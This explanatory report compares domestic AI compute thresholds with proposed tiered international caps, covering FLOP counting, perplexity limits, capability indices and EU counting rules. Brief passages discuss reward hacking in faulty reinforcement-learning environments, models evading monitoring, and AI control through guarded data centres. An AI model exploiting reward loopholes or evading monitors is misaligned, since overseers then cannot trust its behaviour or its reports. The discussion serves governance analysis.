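# Domestic AI thresholds as models for tiered international caps

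## What a threshold, a tier and a cap are

An AI threshold is a stated value or ability at which a rule begins to apply to an AI model or to the company that builds it. The European Union's AI Act, several US state laws and the safety policies of the leading AI companies all use thresholds to put extra duties on the largest or most capable models while leaving the others mostly alone. A tier is the band between two thresholds, with its own duties or permissions. A cap is a stricter limit that nobody may cross without permission. Since 2023 researchers have drafted several international agreements that would cap AI development, and some would raise the cap in stages as developers show that the next stage is safe. No such treaty exists, and the domestic rules are the closest thing to a working model of one, so their details matter to anyone drafting it.

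### Counting the work of training

Most legal thresholds for AI are set as an amount of arithmetic. A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a developer trains it by running data through it and adjusting the parameters a little each time. Engineers count this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The AI Act's definition, which the law firm Pinsent Masons reproduces, is slightly broader: "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s, by contrast, measures a chip's speed in operations per second.

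For most language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. On the way forward through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training then compares the model's output with the right answer and works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more.

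The example from here on is Heron, an invented model with 200 billion parameters that its developer trains on 20 trillion tokens. By the rule, training Heron takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their peak speed, would take about eight weeks to do this. In its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) applies the same rule to a real language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens and gets 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, about a three-hundredth of Heron's total.

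The rule is only approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training, gives a range of 5 to 8 for the multiplier and uses 6, so Heron's true figure could lie between 2 × 10²⁵ and 3.2 × 10²⁵. The difference can be larger for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The custom is to count only those active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does this for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion at a time. With 17 trillion training tokens, that makes 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 400 billion would give about 4 × 10²⁵, which is thirty times as much and would put the model above the EU's main threshold rather than below it.

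Lawmakers adopted this measure despite its roughness because more training compute has tended to produce more capable models, and because developers know the figure early. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes that regulating capabilities themselves would be more direct, but governments often learn of a capability only after training, or even after release.

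### One number, three uses

Suppose a government writes 10²⁵ FLOP into a rule. Heron exceeds that number, and what happens to it depends on what the rule requires or prohibits above 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the rule only requires reporting, Heron's developer informs an authority and carries on. Belfield lists four kinds of reporting duty that governments might impose: giving notice of a large training run, describing physical and digital security, declaring large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, was such a rule. Its threshold was 10²⁶, so Heron would have fallen below it.

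If the rule imposes safety duties, the developer must also look for serious risks in Heron and reduce them. It may still train and sell the model, and it doesn't need permission to start.

If the number is a cap, Heron may not exist until somebody gives permission. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, separate "strict" thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Their comparison of eight international proposals shows how little the bare number reveals. In Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), 10²⁵ is a ban. In two other proposals it is the point at which a developer needs a licence, and the ban starts a hundred times higher, at 10²⁷. Heron is illegal under the first scheme and merely in need of a licence under the other two. (A licensing line is also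 a cap in the sense used here, because it forbids crossing without permission.)

Under a reporting rule or a safety duty, crossing the threshold is lawful and triggers obligations, and a regulator who thinks the developer has fallen short must make the case. Under a cap, crossing the threshold is itself the breach, so the developer must make its case before training starts. Errors in estimating compute also matter more under a cap. The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30 per cent, so a developer could honestly estimate just under 10²⁵ when the true figure is just over. Under a reporting rule, the regulator would miss a few documents, whereas a cap would have let through a model it was meant to prevent.

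Almost every threshold in domestic AI law triggers duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring and untargeted scraping of faces from the internet, but these bans don't depend on a model's size.

### Three domestic templates

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). The model then counts as having systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models, unless its developer successfully contests the classification. The developer must notify the Commission and must assess and reduce the risks. A lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps identify which models are general-purpose at all, so the two thresholds define a tier between them. The developer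 of Thomson-1.0-Large placed its model in that tier, and *Thomson* (2026) reports about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the threshold for the heavier duties, which would apply to Heron.

In the United States, the states have acted before the federal government. California's Senate Bill 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models above a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Heron alone would not bring its maker under this law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written with a Carnegie Endowment group led by Scott Singer, says the law has companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies powers to check their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws.

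AI companies' own frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do, such as giving real help to a person trying to make a biological weapon. The company makes an if-then commitment: if tests show that ability, it will have certain safeguards in place or stop work. Whether Heron triggered such a commitment would depend on its test results, not on its 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

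### A cap that opens in steps

The treaty these templates might serve reverses the usual default by forbidding all development above a stated level until an authorised body certifies that the safety conditions for the next tier are met. Suppose the parties set the first cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, with further tiers up to 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. When developers want to go above 10²⁴, the certifying body examines tests of existing models, security at the data centres, and plans for containing a model that misbehaves. If the body is satisfied, training up to 10²⁵ becomes lawful, and the process repeats for the next tier. Heron would have to wait for two certificates. The treaty would have to state whether a certificate covers one developer or opens the tier to all.

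Parts of this design have already been proposed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that considers AI far beyond human ability a threat to human survival. It would leave training below 10²² FLOP unrestricted, require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and ban anything larger until conditions change. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers a cap that moves. In its Plan A, the United States and China limit capabilities and raise the limit together, at the same rate, according to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman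 of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase. Unlike a treaty, that agreement would be between companies rather than states.

Nobody can reliably predict at what size a model becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues argue that a cap must therefore stop development before a dangerous model exists, since afterwards governments would have to police its use as well as its training. The case for making the cap international is that a company or country that would gladly go slower risks falling behind unless its rivals do the same. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

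Plan A argues that the cap should rise because a freeze would not last. Arms control agreements tend to collapse within a few decades, hidden chips keep working, and better methods reduce the hardware needed for a dangerous model. A freeze also gives up the benefits of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but wants speed limits and coordination with China. A cap that rises on certification fits between these positions, and it gives developers a commercial reason to do safety research, because that research is how they get to build a larger model.

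All of this depends on a reliable certificate, and it may be that nobody knows how to issue one. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, explain that tests fall short because small changes in a question's wording can shift a model's score a good deal, and because no tester can foresee every way a model might do harm. They quote the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, as saying that evaluations cannot currently "act as a 'certification' function". A tiered treaty makes certification harder still, because the certificate has to come before anyone trains a model of the new size, so the evidence for it comes from smaller models. Scher and colleagues go further, saying that nobody knows how to make advanced AI share human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". They would keep the cap for decades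 if necessary, and their possible conditions for lifting it include years of demonstrated success on alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods work.

Plan A partly answers this objection. For models up to the level of the most gifted humans, its case for safety rests mainly on control, which means keeping the models in guarded data centres that they could not leave even if they tried, while other AIs and people watch what they do. Inspectors can examine walls, cables and logs without knowing what a model's goals are. Evidence is even easier to get for less capable models, because a model that fails a well-made test for a dangerous ability probably lacks it. Neither kind of evidence would be enough for superintelligence, and Plan A accepts this for control. The lower tiers therefore remain workable, and the objection is most serious for the top ones. Until somebody finds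 a test for those tiers that the parties trust, a cap with a certification clause is in practice an indefinite ban, and governments that want the next tier will press for a lenient test.

### What the designer has to settle

A treaty of this kind poses seven tasks, and each depends on the ones before it.

1. Choose a measure. Training compute is easy to count in advance but only loosely related to danger. Capability is closer to the danger and harder to test.
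2. Set a number. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the outright bans start anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold spread.
3. Define the trigger. A duty might begin with a developer's own declaration, with an authority's decision or with a test result, and a cap needs one that works before training is complete.
4. Let the parties contest it. A company can argue with a regulator and then go to court. Two governments that disagree about a model have no obvious court to go to.
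5. Provide for revision. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that held, a developer could match Heron with less than 10²⁴ FLOP in about three years.
6. Verify. A cap on total FLOP does not limit how slowly a cheat may work. One thousand H100s could train Heron in about eighteen months, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably spot only data centres roughly ten times that size.
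7. Enforce. Against a company, the European Commission can levy fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can have a model recalled from the market. Nobody holds comparable powers over a state.

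## Choosing what a tier measures

The drafters of a tiered treaty need a measure that meets five criteria. Officials should know its value before training starts, while they can still refuse permission. It should be easy to obtain, hard for developers to manipulate, and checkable by outsiders. It should also track danger, which is the reason for having a cap. In this rough comparison, no candidate meets all five criteria.

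| Measure | Known before training? | Cheap? | Hard to game? | Can an outsider check it? | Related to danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the plan | Yes | Fairly | Partly, from chips and power use | Loosely |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | No | No | No | Only with access to the model | Closely |
| Developer's size or spending | Yes | Yes | Fairly | Yes, if it has audited accounts | Very loosely |
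| Perplexity (how well a model predicts text) | As a forecast | Yes | No | Only with access to the model | Loosely |
| Index combining many test scores | As a forecast | Fairly | No | Only with access to the model | Moderately |

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) made the standard case for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds*, based on its link with capability, and so with danger, and on developers knowing the figure early. Developers also usually can't reduce compute without accepting a worse model, and a large run needs so many chips that outsiders have some chance of noticing it. The expense keeps the number of regulated developers small. Even so, Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination. The safeguards each model needs would depend on the results of that examination.

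Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, disputed the link between training compute and danger. Small new models were regularly outperforming larger ones from a year or two before. Better data, fine-tuning and extra computation at the time of use all raised ability while adding little or nothing to training compute. Hooker expected fixed thresholds to miss much of the risk, and argued that governments, if they used compute at all, should adjust the threshold as the field changed and combine it with other signs of risk.

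These positions conflict less than they seem to, because some mistakes are acceptable in a filter but not in a final decision. Errors do more harm under a cap, which can also block a harmless model altogether, so Hooker's objection matters more for a treaty than for the domestic laws of 2024.

### More ability from the same pretraining

Evidence since then has mostly favoured Hooker. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and the rule of thumb that gave Heron's total covers only this stage. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, such as coding tasks, and the training software rewards successful attempts.

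Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 allow a comparison of the two stages. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives four OpenAI models' scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a column, adds the same models' pretraining loss, a measure of error in predicting text.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
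|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The top three rows have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models rose from 130 to 140 between versions 3.5 and 3.7, while their loss barely changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees the same pattern in OpenAI's data over a longer period. Pretraining quality differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages. Pretraining quality started to improve quickly again only with GPT-5.3.

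The whole field shows a similar shift. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The timing fits the figures for individual models, though it doesn't prove that these methods caused the acceleration.

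Reinforcement learning uses compute that a treaty can include in the total if its counting rules say so. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of a stronger one, can add almost none. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 problems, with worked reasoning from one of Google's models. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP if the chips ran at half speed. Pretraining the original model had taken roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 300,000 times as much. The fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics.

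The same experiment tested extra computation at the time of use. Whenever the model was about to stop, the researchers' software added the word "Wait" and made it continue. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 50 to 57 per cent with no further training. A threshold on training compute cannot capture this kind of gain, because whoever runs the model supplies the extra computation after training.

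Distillation and longer thinking both still depend on somebody's large training run, because distillation needs a stronger teacher model and longer thinking helps only a model that is already good. A compute cap that prevents the next teacher from being trained also prevents any models from being distilled from it. The cap does much less about the models people already have, and there would be many of those at the start of a treaty drafted now.

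### The company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) instead propose, in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, placing duties on developers whose yearly spending on AI research and development passes a level such as $1 billion. A spending threshold applies whether a company focuses on pretraining, reinforcement learning or a method not yet invented. Many risks also come from the company more than from any one model. Thieves may steal its research, staff may misuse an unreleased model, and AI agents may do its engineering with little supervision. Bank regulators similarly examine a bank's capital and controls instead of approving each loan.

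A small developer can still produce a dangerous model. The fine-tuning run by Muennighoff and colleagues used about seven chip-hours and cost very little. A spending threshold would miss someone who did the same with a model for designing pathogens, but would catch a rich company whose models are harmless. Spending is an input, like compute, and an even less direct measure of danger. That matters little for duties such as security, record-keeping and whistleblower protection, which any large developer can reasonably bear, but it makes spending a poor basis for deciding whether Heron may exist.

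California combines the two approaches by adding a revenue test to its compute threshold for the heavier duties. Which companies the law should cover is still an open question there, and Ziosi lists it among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

A developer's financial size works less well as a measure for international tiers than for domestic ones. A government laboratory may publish no accounts, a ministry can spread a programme over several budgets, and $1 billion buys more research in some countries than in others.

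How a company uses its resources may be more informative. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI agents, how well people oversee them, and how the company divides its compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a limit based on the last of these. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, an independent auditor would verify the disclosures, and the share used to make models more capable would be capped. In their worked example, that share falls from 64 to 19 per cent, and most of the difference goes to serving customers. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

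A cap of this kind slows research without requiring anyone to decide which model is too dangerous. But the auditor would have to classify the research, and much of it fits two categories. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

### How perplexity works

In November 2026 OpenAI put forward a measure of what pretraining achieves, as opposed to the work that goes into it. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. To score the model on a text it hasn't seen, take the probability that it gave to each token that actually came next, take the natural logarithm, change the sign, and average over the text. The result is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to that power:

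log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose the text is "the ship reached port", with one token per word, and the model gave those tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 2.08, 1.39 and 1.39. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.39, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

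Good prediction requires knowledge of grammar, facts and, in harder texts, reasoning, so the score reflects general ability. But it also depends on how confident the model is. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate of two models doesn't always have the lower perplexity. Suppose two models predict a text of ten tokens. The first ranks the right token first nine times, with a probability of 0.9, but gives the tenth only 0.0001. The second is right eight times, with a probability of 0.6, and gives the other two right tokens 0.3. The first model is more accurate, but its log-perplexity is 1.02, compared with 0.65 for the second. On large texts such extremes mostly average out, but whether a model exceeds a treaty limit could depend on differences of a few hundredths.

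### OpenAI's proposed limit and Anthropic's reply

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI gets its intelligence from the simple process of training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that the many other techniques mostly harness the result. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, therefore wants developers to compare their models by perplexity. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a passage from the proposal that predicts further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, and predicts that current ways of auditing models will work less well there. Because lower perplexity means a stronger model, developers would agree on a minimum perplexity and stay above it until they reached a stated milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the programs that now read a model's written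 reasoning for signs of trouble.

This is close to the treaty design, with a limit, a safety condition and then another limit, but it lacks the institutions. Constantin reports that when Altman and Brockman backed perplexity a week later, as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", they did not specify a first limit, a checker or a penalty.

One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it reflects better training methods. If a developer matches Heron's performance with a tenth of the FLOP, the compute total falls but the perplexity stays the same. This matters in practice now. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's scores for 13 models on a fixed set of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the old rate, an improvement of 0.1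 takes four and a half years, and at the new rate it takes less than eight months. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI acknowledges the test set is small.

Nobody knows in advance which abilities a model will have at a given score. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Drafters who set a cap at a particular score would therefore be guessing at what it prevents.

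Anthropic answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published its loss curve, praised loss as a research tool and offered to work on shared measures, but gave three reasons against using loss alone as a limit.

Loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. Pachocki had conceded this gap, and Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates its size using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a line that predicts a model's score on Epoch's capability index from its log-perplexity and release date. At constant perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open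 models overall. If that carried over to the leading companies, a perplexity cap would at most halve the speed of progress. It might do less, since developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into the later stages.

Kaplan next objects that a developer could easily cheat by adjusting its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as strong. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the absurd example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single such token in the test text makes the perplexity infinite, yet the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but to catch subtler versions they would have to read the training code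 and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. They would also meet honest changes that look like cheating, such as training a model to predict several tokens at a time.

Davidmanheim points out that perplexity can be hard to compare between companies even when no one cheats. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/4. A model that treats the word as a single token has a perplexity of 4, while one that splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/2 each has a perplexity of 2, although the predictions are equally good. Averaging over characters or words instead of tokens solves this problem. Ivanov's scores don't depend on how a model splits its text, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set.

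Kaplan's last objection is that a limit covering only pretraining would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to teach models aims their makers didn't intend. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks that people or software have set up, and if a task has a loophole, the model can be rewarded for exploiting it. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of these practice environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

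Larsen and colleagues would still accept the proposal if a reasonable third party judged compliance. Because it neglects later training, they would add other limits rather than reject it, and they hope companies would amend the standard as they found flaws. They worry more about overhang, the stock of better methods that builds up while a cap keeps models from advancing. Progress could jump when the cap rises, or if somebody breaks it or steals the methods. A compute cap has the same problem. In a tiered treaty, each certificate could set off such a jump, so the certifying body would have to account for methods that developers had discovered but not yet used.

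Larsen and colleagues are right about the gap in coverage, but Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is more serious. A limit that pushes work into a riskier stage could leave the world worse off, unless the agreement also covers finished models from the start. The two companies' positions on this are close. Pachocki's proposal refers to perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan would add the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica argues that how much development work AI does, and how well people can monitor it, deserve at least as much attention as any measure of performance.

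### Scores on a capability index

A single test of the finished model goes out of date quickly. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, errors in about 6.5 per cent of the questions put the practical ceiling near 93 per cent, so a threshold in MMLU points could no longer separate one leading model from another.

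Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into one scale. It relies on item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability and each test a difficulty, in the same units. In its simplest form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it, and a model two units above that difficulty should score 88 per cent. Software finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. A model therefore doesn't have to take every test, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, and Epoch can add harder tests when the old ones become too easy. Epoch rescales these units for publication. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that the record in November 2026 was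 174, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, would make the index a trigger: a company would have to spend a quarter of its compute on safety by the time its models reach 205. The quarter comes from nuclear power, where safety often takes 20 to 30 per cent of a plant's capital cost. For the score, ptd compares the damage from Chernobyl, about $700 billion, with that from the costliest AI attack so far, at $3 to $6 billion. The gap is a factor of roughly 120 to 230, or seven to eight doublings. If danger doubles every five points, an assumption that ptd calls heavily simplified, disaster on the scale of Chernobyl lies 35 to 40 points above the 169 of the strongest public model at the time of the attack. That gives about 205.

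The calculation is fragile because nothing shows that damage doubles every five points, or that it depends on a general score at all. The proposal is still more precise than most. It sets out a score, a duty and reasons for both, so critics can dispute each separately.

An index would need some repairs before a treaty could use it. Epoch puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154 but gives a range from 151.5 to 158.4. Ivanov cites a trend of 16.6 points a year for the leading models, so the range covers about five months of progress. Adding new tests can also shift the estimates for old models, so the parties would have to agree on a fixed version of the index or on how to update it. Companies now compete for high scores, but a cap would reward a developer for testing its model half-heartedly.

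A general score can also hide a specific danger. A model with ordinary results in most subjects might be exceptionally good at virology, and only a direct test of that ability would reveal it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes trials of this kind, in which novices attempt the steps of a simulated attack with and without a model's help.

### Which measure for which job

Permission to start a training run has to be based mainly on compute, which a developer can estimate in advance. Heron's developer can state 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its application, and inspectors can check that figure against the chips and electricity used. A company's budget is also known before training, but it provides no information about the particular model.

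Perplexity is more useful once the run has begun. Developers track the loss during training and can forecast its final value. A treaty could require Heron's developer to file that forecast and pause if the loss fell well below it. A drop that large would mean the developer had found a better method, which a FLOP count cannot show. This rule would catch unexpected gains that the developer reports honestly, but detecting a disguised loss would require auditors with access to the code.

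After reinforcement learning, a capability index can show whether the finished model belongs in a higher tier than its compute suggested, and tests of dangerous abilities can determine which safeguards it needs. Both assessments should happen before the developer uses the model for its own research, since waiting until public release would leave internal use uncovered. A company's size and spending should trigger the duties that need to be in place before a model exists, such as securing the premises, admitting inspectors and disclosing how the company divides its compute.

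Every check except compute requires access to the model or its developers. Governments that refuse to let a rival's inspectors examine their models would have to rely on compute, and set the threshold lower to allow for reinforcement learning, distillation and extra thinking time that outsiders couldn't see.

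## Setting the number and counting compute towards it

A treaty that grants permission on the basis of compute needs a threshold and a rule for counting compute towards it. Domestic law offers two main thresholds, 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ FLOP in the United States. It also offers one detailed set of counting rules, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ came from

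The American and European thresholds both date from late 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The American threshold was about five times that figure and the European one about half of it.

President Biden's order of October 2023 used 10²⁶ as a stopgap until the Commerce Department could write a definition, and gave no reason for the figure. In effect, the threshold covered no existing models, only the next generation. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The first model that Epoch AI places above 10²⁶, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule that the government has also withdrawn, used 10²⁶ to identify "controlled models", and the states then adopted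 the number, so it is still in use.

EU negotiators settled on 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models of the day, and estimates that training one costs tens of millions of euros.

Both numbers mark a position relative to the models of 2023, and neither rests on evidence that danger begins at a particular size. This is a reasonable way to decide who should file reports. It could also justify a cap at the size of the largest existing model, since that requires only a judgement that nobody should go further yet, not a theory of where danger starts. A cap well below or well above that size needs some other argument.

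The EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP has a clearer derivation. The Act's preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. The European Commission looked at eight models of roughly that size, found that their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and chose 10²³. Its consultation draft had proposed 10²², as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its smaller examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained for research, were unrepresentative.

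The threshold is still an awkward fit. Of the eight models, the one with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, falls below 10²³ FLOP, while the one with the fewest, 600 million, lies above it because its developer used far more data. The Commission therefore treats 10²³ only as an indicator. A model must also generate language, or images or video from text, and there are exceptions on both sides of the threshold. For example, a speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP stays outside the rules if it can do nothing else well.

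### How many models exceed each number

Epoch AI's most detailed count, whose newest models date from about mid-2025, lists 33 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that are probably below it. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP: Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The forecasts below are medians from Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The figure of 77 is calculated from the paper's yearly growth rates.

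| Threshold (FLOP) | Known models, 2025 | Forecast for end of 2026 | Forecast for end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | at least 324 | – | – |
| 10²⁵ | 33 | about 77 | 165 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 24 | 81 |

The count for 10²³ comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which also projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. The real number may be lower. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies had been spending heavily on experiments to find better training methods before committing to long pretraining runs. It adds that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model, but assessments did not put it far ahead of smaller models such as GPT-5.

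All these totals depend on what qualifies as one model. Epoch AI treats V3 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a single model because R1 is V3 with further training. A regulator that counted every variant separately would record far more models.

They also depend on disclosure. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI estimates a language model's compute from its test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B had used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10²⁵, wrongly placing it above the EU's threshold. A government trying to check a rival from outside would face errors of this size.

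### Which computation counts

For the 10²³ indicator, a developer counts only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters. For 10²⁵, the European Commission wants developers to count "cumulative" training compute, which generally covers all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Counts towards 10²⁵ | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Safety tests and other diagnostics |
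| Generating private synthetic data, including any the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| The earlier training of any parameters that the model starts from or merges in | The earlier training of a teacher model used for distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that grade answers in reinforcement learning |
| | Experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them |

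Some of the exclusions are practical. A developer that collects text from the internet can't tell which pages another company's model wrote, so the Commission leaves out public synthetic data. Counting safety tests would give developers a reason to run fewer. But excluding experiments leaves out a lot of compute, because the big companies devote so much to them. Two developers can report the same total for a model even if one used ten times as much compute as the other on experiments to work out how to train it.

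Reinforcement learning isn't named among the stages that count, but it updates the model's parameters, so its compute must be included. The attempts a model generates during this training closely resemble private synthetic data, which suggests that a developer should also count the compute spent on failed attempts. The Commission does not say this explicitly, and the amount of compute could be large.

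California's Senate Bill 53 is more explicit on this point, counting both the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model. It is less explicit on most others, and does not mention synthetic data or set a margin of error. Like the Biden order, it counts "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the EU's definition covers only floating-point ones, so a developer that trained partly with integer operations would have a lower total in Europe than in California. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

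### Two estimates of one model

A developer can estimate the total from the model's design, with the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, or from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

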